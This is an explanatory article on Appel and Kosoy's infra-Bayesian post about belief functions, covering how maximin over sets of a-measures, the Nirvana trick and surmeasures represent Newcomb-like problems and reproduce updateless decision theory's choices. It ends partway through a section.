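# "Belief Functions and Decision Theory": how infra-Bayesianism represents Newcomb-like problems

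## The problem the post addresses and the ideas it starts from

"Belief Functions and Decision Theory" is a technical post that Alex Appel, who writes as Diffractor, and Vanessa Kosoy published on 27 August 2020 on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI alignment research. It is part of infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning and decision-making in which a hypothesis is a set of probability distributions instead of a single one. The post deals with agents whose situation depends on what they would do, for example because someone has predicted their actions. Appel and Kosoy define a kind of belief that such an agent can hold and a rule for acting on it, and prove that the rule picks the same policies as updateless decision theory (explained below).

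The post is the third in a sequence. The introduction went up on 26 August 2020, according to the forum's *Infra-Bayesianism* topic page, and "Basic Inframeasure Theory", which builds the measure theory that the third post relies on, followed a day later. *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* explains that the project began as a short write-up of Vanessa Kosoy's scattered posts on "incomplete models". The mathematics in those posts turned out not to work, Kosoy found a more general object that did, and the write-up took five months. Kosoy originated almost all of the ideas and theorems, while Appel (Diffractor) did the writing and fleshed out the proof sketches. They have since added a note that they no longer recommend the sequence as an introduction because its notation is obsolete and they did not design it for teaching, though some of its results appear nowhere else. They recommend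 Brittany Gelb's *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* to newcomers. Kosoy was a research associate at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in the months after the post came out, and by May 2026 was research lead at CORAL and director of AI research at ALTER, two organisations that work on alignment theory.

### Newcomb's problem and three ways to decide

In Newcomb's problem, an agent faces a clear box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take the opaque box alone ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). Before the agent arrived, a predictor, usually called Omega, forecast its choice and put the million in the opaque box only if it forecast one-boxing. Kosoy described a version with a perfect predictor when Filan interviewed her for the podcast AXRP in March 2021. In *Newcomb's Problem*, a set of MIT OpenCourseWare lecture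 notes, the predictor is right 99% of the time.

Causal decision theory ranks actions by what they cause. The boxes are already sealed, so the agent's choice can't change the probability p that the opaque box is full. One-boxing is worth p × $1,000,000 and two-boxing is worth $1,000 more whatever p is, so a causal decision theorist takes both boxes. Evidential decision theory ranks actions by what the agent should expect on learning that it has taken them. With the 99% predictor, one-boxing is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000 and two-boxing is worth 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000. An evidential decision theorist therefore takes one box and usually gets $1,000,000.

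That success does not extend to every problem with a predictor. In counterfactual mugging, Omega flips a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $100. On tails, it pays the agent $1,000,000, but only if the agent would have paid the $100 on heads. Once the coin has landed heads, paying just loses the agent $100, so the causal and evidential theorists both refuse. Before the flip, however, an agent disposed to pay expects to gain $499,950 (half of $1,000,000 minus half of $100), while one disposed to refuse expects nothing. Kosoy objects to the classical theories because, as she told Filan, their followers would gladly commit to paying if they could but have no internal way to do so.

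Updateless decision theory (UDT) builds the commitment into its decision rule. A policy is a rule that fixes the agent's action after every possible history. A UDT agent chooses the policy that is best as judged before any observation, then follows it. It one-boxes and pays Omega the $100. UDT began as a proposal about how to choose, with no settled account of what the agent believes or how it could form those beliefs. Kosoy told Filan that nobody had given UDT a complete mathematical definition before infra-Bayesianism.

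### Why the true world is not among the agent's hypotheses

Kosoy regards predictors as a special case of a wider problem in learning theory. A Bayesian agent starts with a list of hypotheses, each a complete probabilistic description of its environment, and a prior, which gives each hypothesis a probability. If the prior gives the true environment a positive probability, the setting is called realizable, and a theorem of Blackwell and Dubins guarantees that the agent's predictions about future observations converge to the truth.

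There is no such guarantee if the true hypothesis is not on the list. Gelb gives an example in *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, the opening post of her sequence. An agent watches a coin and assumes it has a fixed but unknown bias, with all biases equally likely, so after h heads in n flips it puts the probability of heads at (h + 1)/(n + 2). The flips actually come in blocks that double in length, starting with one head, two tails, four heads and eight tails. After seven flips the agent has seen five heads and gives heads a probability of 6/9, but the next eight flips are all tails. The error persists however many flips the agent sees, because at the end of each block it gives a probability of about two-thirds to the side that will not come up at all in the next block.

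Adding hypotheses would solve the coin-watcher's problem, but not that of an agent that is part of its world. Such an agent has to compute with all of its hypotheses, so each must be simpler to compute than the agent itself. The world contains the agent and much else, so none of them can describe the whole world exactly. Gelb calls this irreflexivity. Kosoy gave Filan another argument for the same conclusion. An agent that is told what it is about to do may do the opposite, so an agent that tries to model itself perfectly runs into a loop. The same argument applies to predictors. If Omega has a perfect model of Bob, Bob cannot have a perfect model of Omega, because that model would include a perfect model of Bob.

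A commenter on Gelb's post doubted that learning requires exact simulation. The commenter's example was an unknown function on graphs that is one of two candidates. One gives the size of the largest clique (a set of nodes that are all joined to one another), and the other gives the size of the largest independent set (a set of nodes of which no two are joined). Both are intractable to compute in general, but one query settles which function it is, because on a complete graph with n nodes the first gives n and the second gives 1. Another commenter granted the example but called it contrived. An agent in the real world would need a class of hypotheses that someone can actually write down, that the agent can feasibly learn, and that contains an exact description of the universe, which seemed extremely implausible to the second commenter. The exchange leaves non-realizability as a near-certainty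 for any practical agent, but not as a theorem about every learning problem.

Non-realizability means that the true environment is missing from the agent's hypotheses. Embedded agency is MIRI's name for the study of agents as parts of the physical world, unlike the textbook agent, which has input and output channels but no body. Both became central to Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda, a research programme she first described in 2018. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), she gives its goal as a general mathematical theory of intelligent agents. Researchers could use such a theory to build models in which they prove that a given AI design is aligned, much as cryptographers prove that a protocol is secure. A proof would still leave doubt about the model's assumptions, but people could examine those.

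Kosoy starts from AIXI, Marcus Hutter's idealised agent, which considers every computable environment, gives more weight to simpler ones, and maximises expected utility. She lists its defects and wants a theory of agents without them. AIXI is uncomputable, while real agents have limited computing power. It can value only its own observations, while people care about things they never see. It describes the world from the viewpoint of its own sensors, and physicists don't describe it that way. It also defines an ideal agent without giving a way to tell which real systems are agents and what they want.

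The remaining defect motivates the post. AIXI does well on average over its prior, but Kosoy wants a guarantee that a learning agent will converge to the best available behaviour in each particular environment. She points out that we observe only one universe, and that universe is not in the prior. Learning theorists have a rich theory of non-realizable prediction and classification, but far less for reinforcement learning, where an agent's actions affect what it sees next. Kosoy lists other ways to address this gap, such as aiming for the hypothesis closest to the truth, but she does not see how any of them would reproduce infra-Bayesianism's results on Newcomb-like problems, where what the agent encounters depends on its policy.

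### Sets of environments and the worst case

The remedy that Diffractor and Vanessa propose is to stop describing the environment completely. An agent may be able to learn that every other bit it receives is 0 even if the remaining bits are beyond any computer. A hypothesis then amounts to a property that the environment may have, and formally it is the set B of all environments with that property. (An environment here is a rule that gives the probabilities of the next observation after any history and action.) The agent has no probabilities over the members of B, so it ranks each policy π by the worst of them and chooses

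argmax over π of min over e in B of E_{π·e}[U],

where π·e is the probability distribution over histories that results when policy π meets environment e, and U is the agent's utility function. This is the maximin rule. "Murphy" is the sequence's name for the imagined adversary that picks the worst environment in B. Murphy is a way of talking about the "min" in the formula, and an agent whose environment is not out to get it will do better than the minimum. What the rule provides is a floor. If the true environment has the property, then however complicated it is otherwise, the agent's expected utility is at least the maximin value.

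Gelb's post gives an example in which guaranteeing a minimum expected payoff helps the agent. There are two independent yes-or-no questions, each with a 50% chance of the answer "yes". Omega picks one, and the agent may bet on the answer, winning $1.10 if right and losing $1 if wrong. Bob, a Bayesian who assumes that his choice of answer doesn't affect which question he gets, values the bet at 0.5 × $1.10 − 0.5 × $1 = $0.05 and accepts. But Omega knows both the true answers and how Bob will respond, and it picks a question he will get wrong whenever there is one. Bob wins only if he would have been right on both, which has probability 1/4, so the bet's actual expected value is 0.25 × $1.10 − 0.75 × $1 = −$0.475. Ingrid, the infra-Bayesian, has a set that includes every way Omega might pick the question. Whatever answers she plans to give, betting has a negative expected value under some member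 of the set, while declining is worth $0 under all of them, so she declines.

Ingrid's caution stops short of paranoia because an infra-Bayesian agent still has an ordinary prior over hypotheses. As Kosoy explained to Filan, the agent takes the worst case inside each set and then averages those worst cases, weighted by the prior. A hypothesis on which disaster follows whatever the agent does adds the same amount to every policy's score, so it does not affect the choice.

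Sets of probability distributions are enough for choosing a policy once and for all. For an agent that revises its beliefs as it goes, Appel and Kosoy need a slightly richer object, the a-measure, short for "affine measure". It is a pair (λμ, b), in which μ is a probability distribution, λ ≥ 0 scales it up or down, and b ≥ 0 is a guaranteed amount of utility. If f gives the utility of each outcome, the a-measure has the value

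λE_μ[f] + b.

An ordinary distribution is the case λ = 1, b = 0. With λ = 0.5, b = 0.2 and an average utility of 0.6 under μ, the value is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.5. The value of a set of a-measures is the lowest value among its members. The scale λ records how well a distribution predicted what the agent has seen. If one member of the set gave an observation probability 0.5 and another gave it 0.01, each member's λ is multiplied by that probability, so the agent does not treat them as equally good guesses. The offset b records utility from the histories that did not happen. Without it, the agent's later choices could contradict its earlier plans.

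The introduction lists three goals for a theory built from these parts. One is that an agent's updates should be dynamically consistent. If two policies differ only after some history h, and after seeing h the agent prefers how one of them continues, it should have preferred that policy from the start.

Hypotheses should also contain nothing redundant, so that any two different hypotheses differ in some way that affects the agent. Sets of environments don't meet this requirement. For example, a set might contain one environment that always yields outcome 0 and another that always yields outcome 1. Adding a third that yields 0 after action 0 and 1 after action 1 changes the set but not the hypothesis, because whichever action the agent's policy prescribes, the third environment behaves exactly like one of the first two. The post therefore takes a function from policies to sets of a-measures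 as its central object.

The last requirement is a rigorous version of a device for predictors that Appel and Kosoy call the Nirvana trick.

### The Nirvana trick

Omega, the predictor in Newcomb's problem, responds to the agent's policy. An ordinary reinforcement learning environment cannot represent this because it responds only to the agent's actions. Omega can instead be written as a function of the policy, the history so far and the latest action. Fixing the policy in this function gives an ordinary environment, and doing this for every possible policy gives a set of ordinary environments, which infra-Bayesianism takes as a hypothesis. In Newcomb's problem the set has two environments. In one, the prediction is fixed as "one-box" and the opaque box is full. In the other, the prediction is fixed as "two-box" and the opaque box is empty.

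This is not yet Newcomb's problem, because the policy written into the environment need not match the agent's real one, so Murphy can pair a one-boxer with an empty box. An added rule fixes this by sending the agent to Nirvana, a special observation with an enormous reward, if it ever acts against the written policy. The table shows the agent's payoffs, with the effect of the rule in the two cells where the policies disagree.

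| Agent's actual policy | "One-box" written in | "Two-box" written in | Worst case without Nirvana | Worst case with Nirvana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-box | $1,000,000 | $0, replaced by Nirvana | $0 | $1,000,000 |
| Two-box | $1,001,000, replaced by Nirvana | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |

Without the rule, the worst case is $0 for one-boxing and $1,000 for two-boxing, so a maximin agent takes both boxes. With the rule, Murphy never chooses a cell that contains Nirvana, so the worst cases become $1,000,000 and $1,000, and the agent takes one box. The minimisation has the same effect as assuming that Omega predicts correctly, although no single environment in the set refers to the agent's real policy.

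This representation also works for a fallible predictor. Suppose the content of the opaque box follows the written policy 99% of the time. The two cells in which the written and real policies agree then have expected payoffs of $990,000 and $11,000, the same figures the evidential theorist reached, and the other two still hold Nirvana. Omega's mistakes are chance events within an environment, separate from a mismatch between the written policy and the real one.

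In the interview with Filan, Kosoy defends the agent's seemingly odd belief that paradise awaits anyone who surprises Omega. Kosoy argues that experience never contradicts this belief, because a good predictor's forecasts do not fail, so the agent never sees a case where it should have been rewarded but wasn't.

### Infinite reward or reward 1 forever

The reward for Nirvana must be large enough that Murphy always loses by mispredicting. Appel and Kosoy considered two settings. In one, Nirvana counts as infinite reward, and in the other it counts as a reward of 1, the maximum for a single step, at every step from then on.

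The finite version fails when the agent has little chance of exposing a false prediction. Suppose an accurate prediction gives the agent an expected utility of 0.5. A false one gives it 0.1, except for a 1% chance that the agent gets to act against the written policy and enters Nirvana at once, for a utility of 1. The false prediction then has an expected utility of 0.99 × 0.1 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.109, well below 0.5, so Murphy mispredicts and the model no longer represents the problem correctly. A long delay before Nirvana has the same effect. If the agent discounts each step by a factor γ, a reward of 1 from step t onward is worth γ^t, which is about 0.005 for γ = 0.9 and t = 50. If the reward is infinite, any nonzero chance of Nirvana, however small or distant, makes the false prediction infinitely good for the agent.

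The post uses infinite reward because Appel and Kosoy wanted to match UDT in full, and the finite version covers only predictors whose errors would be discovered fairly soon and with a fair probability. This choice complicates the mathematics. The underlying theory uses measures with negative parts in its intermediate steps, and a negative amount of Nirvana would be worth minus infinity, so they had to rule out such measures case by case. Hypotheses that contain Nirvana also do not mix properly into a prior until it is removed.

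The post also allows only deterministic policies. An agent that tossed a coin to choose between one-boxing and two-boxing would have a 50% chance of contradicting whichever policy the environment contained, and so would have infinite expected utility in every environment in the set. An agent that wants to randomise must instead use a random number generator in its environment, which may be biased or open to Omega's inspection.

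Giving a reward of 1 forever avoids most of these complications and connects more directly to learning theory, but Diffractor and Vanessa Kosoy left it for a later post. Kosoy has since found ways to replace the reward with a formal impossibility. *Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism* develops this approach.

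## Belief functions and the three kinds of hypothesis

### Partial policies and their outcomes

A policy for an agent that acts forever is an infinite object, so Appel and Kosoy build policies up from finite pieces. A partial policy gives an action after some histories and leaves the agent's behaviour undefined after others. If it gives an action after a history, it must also give the actions the agent took earlier in that history. A policy stub is a partial policy that gives no actions after some finite time. A full policy gives an action after every history that its earlier actions allow.

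Suppose an agent presses button 1 or 2 at each step and then sees a red or green light. The partial policy "press 1, then press 2 if the light is red" gives no action after a green light. An agent that follows it will reach exactly one of three histories at which the instructions run out: 1-green, 1-red-2-red or 1-red-2-green. These histories make up the partial policy's outcome set, F(π). If every light is equally likely to be red or green, they have probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. Shortening the policy to "press 1" merges the last two into 1-red, which has probability 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2. Appel and Kosoy call this merging a projection. It leaves the scale λ and the offset b of an a-measure unchanged.

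A belief function Θ assigns to every partial policy π a nonempty set Θ(π) of a-measures over F(π). If the agent knows only that the lights are either fair or always red, the set for the partial policy above contains the distributions (1/2, 1/4, 1/4) and (0, 1, 0). An ordinary environment is the special case in which each policy gets a single distribution. In Dempster–Shafer theory, "belief function" means something different, a function that gives each event a number for how strongly the evidence supports it. The agent chooses the full policy π whose set Θ(π) has the highest worst-case value, considering only Nirvana-free a-measures.

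Belief functions remove the redundancy in sets of environments. A copycat, such as the environment whose outcome copies the agent's action, adds nothing new to any Θ(π), so a set produces the same Θ with or without it. Diffractor and Vanessa provide tools for recovering a set of environments from Θ under suitable conditions. The recovered set is the largest one that produces Θ, so it includes all the copycats. Some belief functions do not come from any set of environments, including the one for a standard decision problem.

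### What makes a belief function a hypothesis

As defined so far, Θ can assign unrelated sets to two nearly identical policies. Appel and Kosoy use the word "hypothesis" only for belief functions that meet nine conditions.

Four of these conditions carry over from the theory of single sets of a-measures. Closure, convexity and upper completeness put each set into a standard form by adding every a-measure that could never change a worst case. For example, an equal mixture of two members has the average of their values, which is never below the lower of the two, so adding the mixture leaves the worst case unchanged. The fourth condition sets a common upper bound on λ and b for the minimal members, which determine the worst case.

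Normalisation fixes the scale by requiring that the lowest value any policy gets is 0 when every history has utility 0, and that the highest is 1 when every history has utility 1. Appel and Kosoy apply this condition to all policies together, because rescaling each policy's set separately would distort comparisons between policies and break dynamic consistency.

A hypothesis must meet two conditions on Nirvana. First, Murphy must have a Nirvana-free option for every policy, since otherwise the agent would neglect everything else to pursue an infinite reward. Second, removing all the a-measures that contain Nirvana must leave a well-formed hypothesis. Roughly, this rules out sets with an essential member that looks Nirvana-free for now but later leads to Nirvana whatever the agent does.

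The remaining two, consistency and Hausdorff continuity, tie the sets for different policies together.

Consistency makes the finite and infinite levels determine each other. In one direction, an a-measure belongs to Θ(π) exactly when its projection to every stub of π belongs to that stub's set:

Θ(π) = ⋂ over stubs s ≤ π of {M : the projection of M to s is in Θ(s)}.

Suppose the agent believes that a light will come on at some unknown time. The light may still be off after any finite number of steps, so the infinite history in which it never comes on agrees with the hypothesis at every finite stage. Consistency therefore requires Θ to include that history.

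In the other direction, the set for a partial policy must come from the full policies that extend it:

Θ(π) = the closed convex hull of ⋃ over full policies π′ ≥ π of the projections of Θ(π′) to π.

The closed convex hull of a set contains its members, all their mixtures, and all limits of those mixtures. This equation keeps dead ends out of the finite levels. Suppose an environment behaves normally for nine steps and then sends every agent to Nirvana. Nirvana would not appear within a nine-step stub, but no full policy could continue from there without reaching it. A Nirvana-free hypothesis can therefore contain the environment's nine-step beginning only if that beginning also arises in some other way. Appel and Kosoy prove that the values of Θ on stubs alone, or on full policies alone, determine all of Θ, provided those values satisfy matching versions of the conditions.

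Hausdorff continuity limits the influence of the distant future. The distance between two policies is γ^t, where t is the first time they differ and γ is a number below 1. With γ = 0.9, policies that first differ at step 100 are about 0.00003 apart. The condition requires nearby policies to have nearby sets of Nirvana-free a-measures, meaning that each member of either set has a close neighbour in the other. (The comparison leaves out a-measures with very large λ + b. These are never needed for a worst case, but they would put almost any two sets far apart.)

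Iterated Newcomb's problem shows how Omega's choices can depend on the agent's policy. Omega can use a rule that fills the box in each round only if it predicts that the agent will one-box in the next 100 rounds. Under this rule, a change of plan for round 1,000,000 has no effect before about round 999,900. Omega cannot make the first box depend on whether the agent will one-box forever. An agent that always one-boxes has almost the same policy as one that two-boxes only in round 1,000,000, yet only the agent that always one-boxes would find the first box full. Omega can still take the whole policy into account if it gives distant rounds little weight. For instance, if round k changes the probability of a full box by 2^−k, round 20 changes it by about one in a million.

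Without a condition such as Hausdorff continuity, there might be no best policy. Suppose that, at the start, Omega pays the agent 1 − 2^−n if the agent will first take both boxes in round n, and nothing if it never will. Waiting one more round always increases the payment, but an agent that waits forever gets nothing. Hausdorff continuity excludes this problem, and Appel and Kosoy use it to prove that an optimal policy exists for every hypothesis with a continuous utility function.

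### Causal, pseudocausal and acausal

The three kinds of hypothesis differ in how the outcome may depend on the policy.

A causal hypothesis comes from a set of ordinary environments, possibly containing Nirvana. Formally, for any a-measure in any Θ(π), there must be a single environment, with a weight λ and an offset b, that produces this a-measure when it is paired with π and some member of Θ(π′) when it is paired with any other policy π′. Requiring a single environment is strict, because an environment's responses to a short policy and to an extension of it must agree under projection, so what the environment does now cannot depend on what the agent will do later.

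A pseudocausal hypothesis contains no Nirvana and satisfies a weaker condition. For all partial policies π and π′,

if (m, b) ∈ Θ(π) and supp(m) ⊆ F(π′), then (m, b) ∈ Θ(π′).

Here m is the measure λμ, and its support, supp(m), is roughly the set of histories to which it gives positive probability. In words, if something could happen to an agent with policy π, and π′ would have acted the same way in every situation that actually arises, then it must also be possible for an agent with policy π′, even if the two policies differ in situations of probability zero.

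An acausal hypothesis is Nirvana-free and meets the nine conditions, with no further restriction.

Ordinary Newcomb's problem is pseudocausal. A one-boxer's outcome is a history in which the agent takes one box, and a two-boxer can't produce that history, so the condition never requires one policy's outcome to be possible under the other. Death in Damascus, in which Death predicts which of two cities the agent will flee to and waits there, is pseudocausal too, because the agent has to go somewhere and its choice reveals a wrong prediction. Counterfactual mugging is pseudocausal because the coin lands heads half the time, and the agent then shows whether it pays. XOR blackmail, in which a predictor sends a demand for money if either a disaster has struck or the agent would pay, but not both, is also pseudocausal.

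Perfect prediction therefore isn't enough to make a problem acausal. Appel and Kosoy give a rule of thumb based on what the agent gains by accepting a local loss. The problem isn't acausal if the agent makes a bad situation worse to stop it from arising. For example, suppose a perfect predictor threatens only people who would give in. It could threaten someone who would refuse only by mispredicting them, and their refusal would then prove the prediction wrong. The problem is acausal if the agent must make a good situation worse so that it can arise, because a false prediction can then keep the agent out of the situation where its actions would have proved the prediction wrong.

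The rule matches the agent's choices more closely than it matches the formal condition. A person who would refuse can be left alone, and a person who would give in acts the same way when left alone. Pseudocausality therefore requires that the person who would give in can also be left alone, which a literal description of the threat problem does not allow. Adding that outcome is harmless because it is better than being threatened, so Murphy will not choose it. In the next problem, pseudocausality adds a worse outcome.

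### Transparent Newcomb with a perfect predictor

In Transparent Newcomb, the agent can see whether the main box is full before choosing. In the post's version, Omega puts $100 in the main box if it predicts that the agent would take only that box upon seeing it full. The other box always holds $1. A policy specifies an action for each of the two things the agent might see. The policy (1, 2) means taking one box if the main box is full and both if it is empty, and the other three policies are written the same way.

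If the predictor is perfect, an agent with policy (1, 1) or (1, 2) finds a full box and gets $100. An agent with policy (2, 1) or (2, 2) finds an empty box. Under (2, 1) it takes only that box and gets nothing, and under (2, 2) it takes both and gets $1. UDT therefore recommends one-boxing when the box is full.

Applying the Nirvana trick to the four policies gives four environments, but the worst cases come out wrong.

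| Agent's policy (if full, if empty) | Payoff if Omega is right | Worst case over the four environments | Policy written into the worst environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | $100 | $0 | (2, 1) |
| (1, 2) | $100 | $1 | (2, 2) |
| (2, 1) | $0 | $0 | (2, 1) |
| (2, 2) | $1 | $1 | (2, 2) |

Suppose an agent with policy (1, 2) is in the environment with (2, 2), "always two-box", written into it. The box is empty, so the agent takes both boxes, as the written policy specifies. It would contradict the environment only on seeing a full box, which never happens, so it never reaches Nirvana and leaves with $1. The best worst case is now $1, and both (1, 2) and always two-boxing achieve it, so a maximin agent has no reason to prefer the policy that UDT recommends.

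Pseudocausality fails because of the outcome "the box is empty and the agent takes both". This outcome is in Θ(2, 2), and an agent with policy (1, 2) would act the same way in that history, so pseudocausality requires the outcome to be in Θ(1, 2) too. But in the correct description of the problem, Θ(1, 2) contains only "the box is full and the agent takes one". Adding the empty-box outcome would lower the value of (1, 2) from $100 to $1.

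A belief function can represent this problem correctly. If Θ lists the correct outcome for each policy, maximin gives $100 and agrees with UDT. But the attempt to derive this Θ from a set of environments fails.

### Noise and infinitesimal chances

The problem becomes pseudocausal, and the representation works, if Omega sometimes makes mistakes. Suppose Omega gets the box wrong with probability ε = 0.01. In the environment with "always two-box" written into it, the box is then full 1% of the time. When the box is full, an agent with policy (1, 2) takes one box, contradicts the written policy and enters Nirvana. That makes the false prediction infinitely good for the agent, so Murphy has to predict correctly. Policy (1, 2) is therefore worth 0.99 × $100 + 0.01 × $1 = $99.01, and always two-boxing is worth 0.99 × $1 + 0.01 × $101 = $2.

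The noise can also come from the agent. Appel and Kosoy describe an agent that forms an intention and then, with a small probability, explores by doing the opposite. When the agent is about to explore, Omega also does the opposite of what it normally does with the box. Suppose the written prediction is that the agent intends to two-box whatever it sees, while its actual policy is (1, 2). On an exploration step, Omega fills the box. The agent sees the full box and intends to take one, but exploration makes it take both. Its intention contradicts the prediction, so it enters Nirvana even though its action matches. Every false prediction now has some chance of being contradicted. This requires an agent that sometimes acts against its own intention, and an Omega that responds to whether the agent is about to explore.

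The value jumps at ε = 0, so letting ε shrink to zero does not recover the perfect predictor. For the agent with policy (1, 2) facing the false prediction, the value is infinite at ε = 0.01, at ε = 0.001 and at every smaller positive ε, but it is $1 at ε = 0. If a set contains environments with all these positive error rates, adding its limits brings back the bad environment at ε = 0.

Surmeasures preserve the infinite value in the limit. A surmeasure is a measure that also labels each history ending in Nirvana "possible" or "impossible". A history with positive probability must be labelled "possible". A history with probability zero may be too, in which case its probability counts as 0+, an infinitesimal. In Transparent Newcomb, the false prediction now gives probability 1 to the empty box and probability 0+ to a full box followed by one-boxing and Nirvana. Any chance of an infinite reward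 is infinitely valuable, so Murphy avoids this option and the value of (1, 2) rises to $100. This works only because the reward is infinite, since a 0+ chance of a finite reward would add nothing.

Theorem 1 shows that this addition is less arbitrary than it looks. Appel and Kosoy define a new distance, the surmetric, as the larger of the usual distance between two a-measures and γ^t, where t is the length of the shortest Nirvana history that is possible under one and impossible under the other. The versions with errors of 0.01, 0.001 and so on get closer and closer together, since the same Nirvana history is possible in all of them. The version with no error stays at least γ^t away from each of them, which is 0.81 if the Nirvana history is two steps long and γ = 0.9. The theorem shows that adding a limit for every sequence that gets closer together in this way produces exactly the surmeasures,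 and that the surmetric gives the same notion of convergence as simply requiring that Nirvana, once possible along a sequence, stay possible in the limit.

A causal hypothesis built from surmeasures is called surcausal. It corresponds to a set of "survironments", environments in which some observations may have probability 0+.

### Adding and removing Nirvana

Theorem 3.1 uses stubs to connect pseudocausal hypotheses with causal ones. Given a pseudocausal hypothesis Θ and a stub π, the construction starts with the a-measures that Θ assigns to π and to every shorter stub that π extends. Wherever π continues past the end of a history, the construction adds π's next action and then Nirvana. The causal set for π is the closed convex hull of the results. By Theorem 3.1, the resulting hypothesis is always causal, and deleting every a-measure with Nirvana gives back Θ exactly. Deleting Nirvana from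 any causal hypothesis also leaves a pseudocausal one.

In Newcomb's problem, for example, the shortest stub is the empty policy, whose only outcome is the empty history. Extending that history for a one-boxer gives "take one box, then Nirvana", so the one-boxer's set contains $1,000,000 and Nirvana, while the two-boxer's contains $1,000 and Nirvana. One environment that fits these sets gives a one-boxer $1,000,000 and a two-boxer Nirvana, and another gives a one-boxer Nirvana and a two-boxer $1,000. These are the two environments of the Nirvana trick. The other pure combinations, in which both agents get money or both get Nirvana, are copycats of these two.

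Theorem 3.2 connects acausal and surcausal hypotheses in the same way. The construction differs only in giving probability 0+ to each newly added Nirvana history that would otherwise have probability zero. Perfect Transparent Newcomb can therefore be represented as a set of survironments rather than environments.

Someone who finds Nirvana ugly can drop it and work with Θ alone, while someone who wants to think in terms of environments can keep them and add Nirvana. Deleting Nirvana and adding it again need not restore the original hypothesis, because two causal hypotheses may contain different a-measures with Nirvana and become identical once these are removed. This loss never affects a decision, since Appel and Kosoy prove that two hypotheses give every policy the same value under every utility function exactly when their Nirvana-free parts are the same.

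### The 2021 reformulation

Appel returned to these definitions in April 2021 in "The Many Faces of Infra-Beliefs", finding the earlier post somewhat embarrassing because it was cluttered with technical conditions. The new version has five conditions instead of nine and classifies hypotheses by what a state of the world must contain. For a causal hypothesis, a state is a deterministic environment, which fixes a response to anything the agent might do. For a pseudocausal hypothesis, a state is a "destiny", a complete history of actions and observations. For an acausal hypothesis, a state is a destiny together with the agent's policy.

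Nirvana then follows from the mathematics. The agent receives the next observation if it acts as its destiny prescribes, but any other action contradicts the destiny and leaves no possibilities. Murphy is then minimizing over an empty set, and the minimum is by convention infinite, or 1 if utilities run from 0 to 1. Appel could therefore turn a pseudocausal hypothesis into a causal one by adding a state, called Nirvana, for this contradiction.

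The reformulation also shows why perfect Transparent Newcomb is difficult. The destiny "the box is empty and the agent takes both" is compatible with policy (1, 2), and only a record of the policy in the state can exclude it. Deleting that record turns any acausal hypothesis into a pseudocausal one, but it also allows predictors to be wrong, which may lower a policy's value.

Appel gives a condition under which the translation preserves values when Nirvana is worth 1. For hypotheses made of ordinary probability distributions and utility functions that never exceed x, the translation preserves values if the chance that the agent exposes a false prediction is at least x times the shift in probabilities that the false prediction causes. With x = 0.5, a false prediction that shifts 30% of the probability must have at least a 15% chance of exposure. In perfect Transparent Newcomb, the false prediction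 shifts all of the probability and has no chance of exposure, so the condition fails for every positive x.

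## Updating on an observation and the match with updateless decision theory

Under the maximin rule, the agent chooses a whole policy before it has seen anything. Partway through its history, it needs a belief function for the remaining decisions, and using that function should not lead it to abandon a plan it had good reason to make. Definition 28 of the post gives Appel and Kosoy's rule for revising Θ.

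### How the update works

Suppose the agent has observed a history h. Besides Θ, the update needs a utility function U and an off-history policy π¬h, which fixes what the agent does everywhere except after h. For each way of continuing after h, the agent joins the continuation to π¬h and takes the set that Θ assigns to the combined policy. It discards every a-measure with a positive probability of Nirvana outside h, which would otherwise produce an infinite offset. Each remaining a-measure (m, b) becomes

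(1/P) × (m on h, b + E_m[U off h] − W).

The first part, "m on h", is m restricted to the histories that begin with h, with h cut off the front. E_m[U off h] is the expected utility that m gives to all the other histories. Those histories can no longer happen, so the update removes them from the measure and adds their expected utility to the offset.

The constants W and P rescale the results to run from 0 to 1. W is the agent's worst-case value if every history through h is worth 0 and the others keep their usual utility. P = B − W, where B is the highest worst-case value the agent can secure, given π¬h, if every history through h is worth 1 instead.

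An ordinary Bayesian agent has a single distribution, so the utility of the histories that did not happen adds the same amount to every option, and the agent can ignore it. With a set of distributions, that amount differs between distributions and affects which one is the worst case.

For example, suppose distribution A gave the observation a probability of 0.5 and distribution B gave it 0.01. Option x now has utility 0.9 under A and 0.5 under B, while option y has 0.1 under A and 0.6 under B. If the agent only scales these by the probabilities, x is worth 0.45 under A and 0.005 under B, and y is worth 0.05 and 0.006. The worst cases are 0.005 for x and 0.006 for y, so the agent picks y. It gives up 0.4 under A to gain 0.001 under B, even though the observation was very unlikely under B.

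Now suppose the other histories had an average utility of 0.2 under A and 0.8 under B. The offsets are 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 and 0.99 × 0.8 = 0.792. With these added, the worst-case value is 0.55 for x and 0.15 for y, so the agent picks x, as it would have before the observation.

### Counterfactual mugging after heads

The offset also explains why an infra-Bayesian agent pays in counterfactual mugging even after the coin lands heads. Suppose Omega still asks for $100 on heads but the prize on tails is $10,000, and utility rises linearly with money, from 0 for losing $100 to 1 for winning $10,000. Ending with $0 then has utility 100/10,100, or about 0.0099.

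The hypothesis contains one environment with "pay" written in and one with "refuse". Once the coin lands heads, both have a measure of 0.5 left, and their offsets record what the agent would have received on tails. That is 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 in the first environment and 0.5 × 0.0099 = 0.00495 in the second. Definition 28 gives these values before rescaling:

| Policy written into the environment | Offset from tails | Value if the agent pays | Value if the agent refuses |
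|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | 0.5 | 0.5 | Nirvana |
| Refuse | 0.00495 | Nirvana | 0.0099 |

Murphy avoids Nirvana, so paying is worth 0.5 and refusing is worth 0.0099. The constant W is the lower of the two offsets, 0.00495. B is 1, because an agent that pays would get a utility of 1 on tails and, by stipulation, 1 on heads. P is therefore 1 − 0.00495 = 0.99505. After rescaling, paying is worth (0.5 − 0.00495)/0.99505 ≈ 0.4975 and refusing is worth about 0.0050, so the updated agent still pays.

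The agent would refuse to pay if either the offsets or Nirvana were missing. Without the offsets, paying is worth 0 and refusing is worth 0.00495. With the offsets but no Nirvana, Murphy can pair a paying agent with the "refuse" environment, so paying is worth 0.00495 and refusing is worth 0.0099.

### A scale term that resembles a probability

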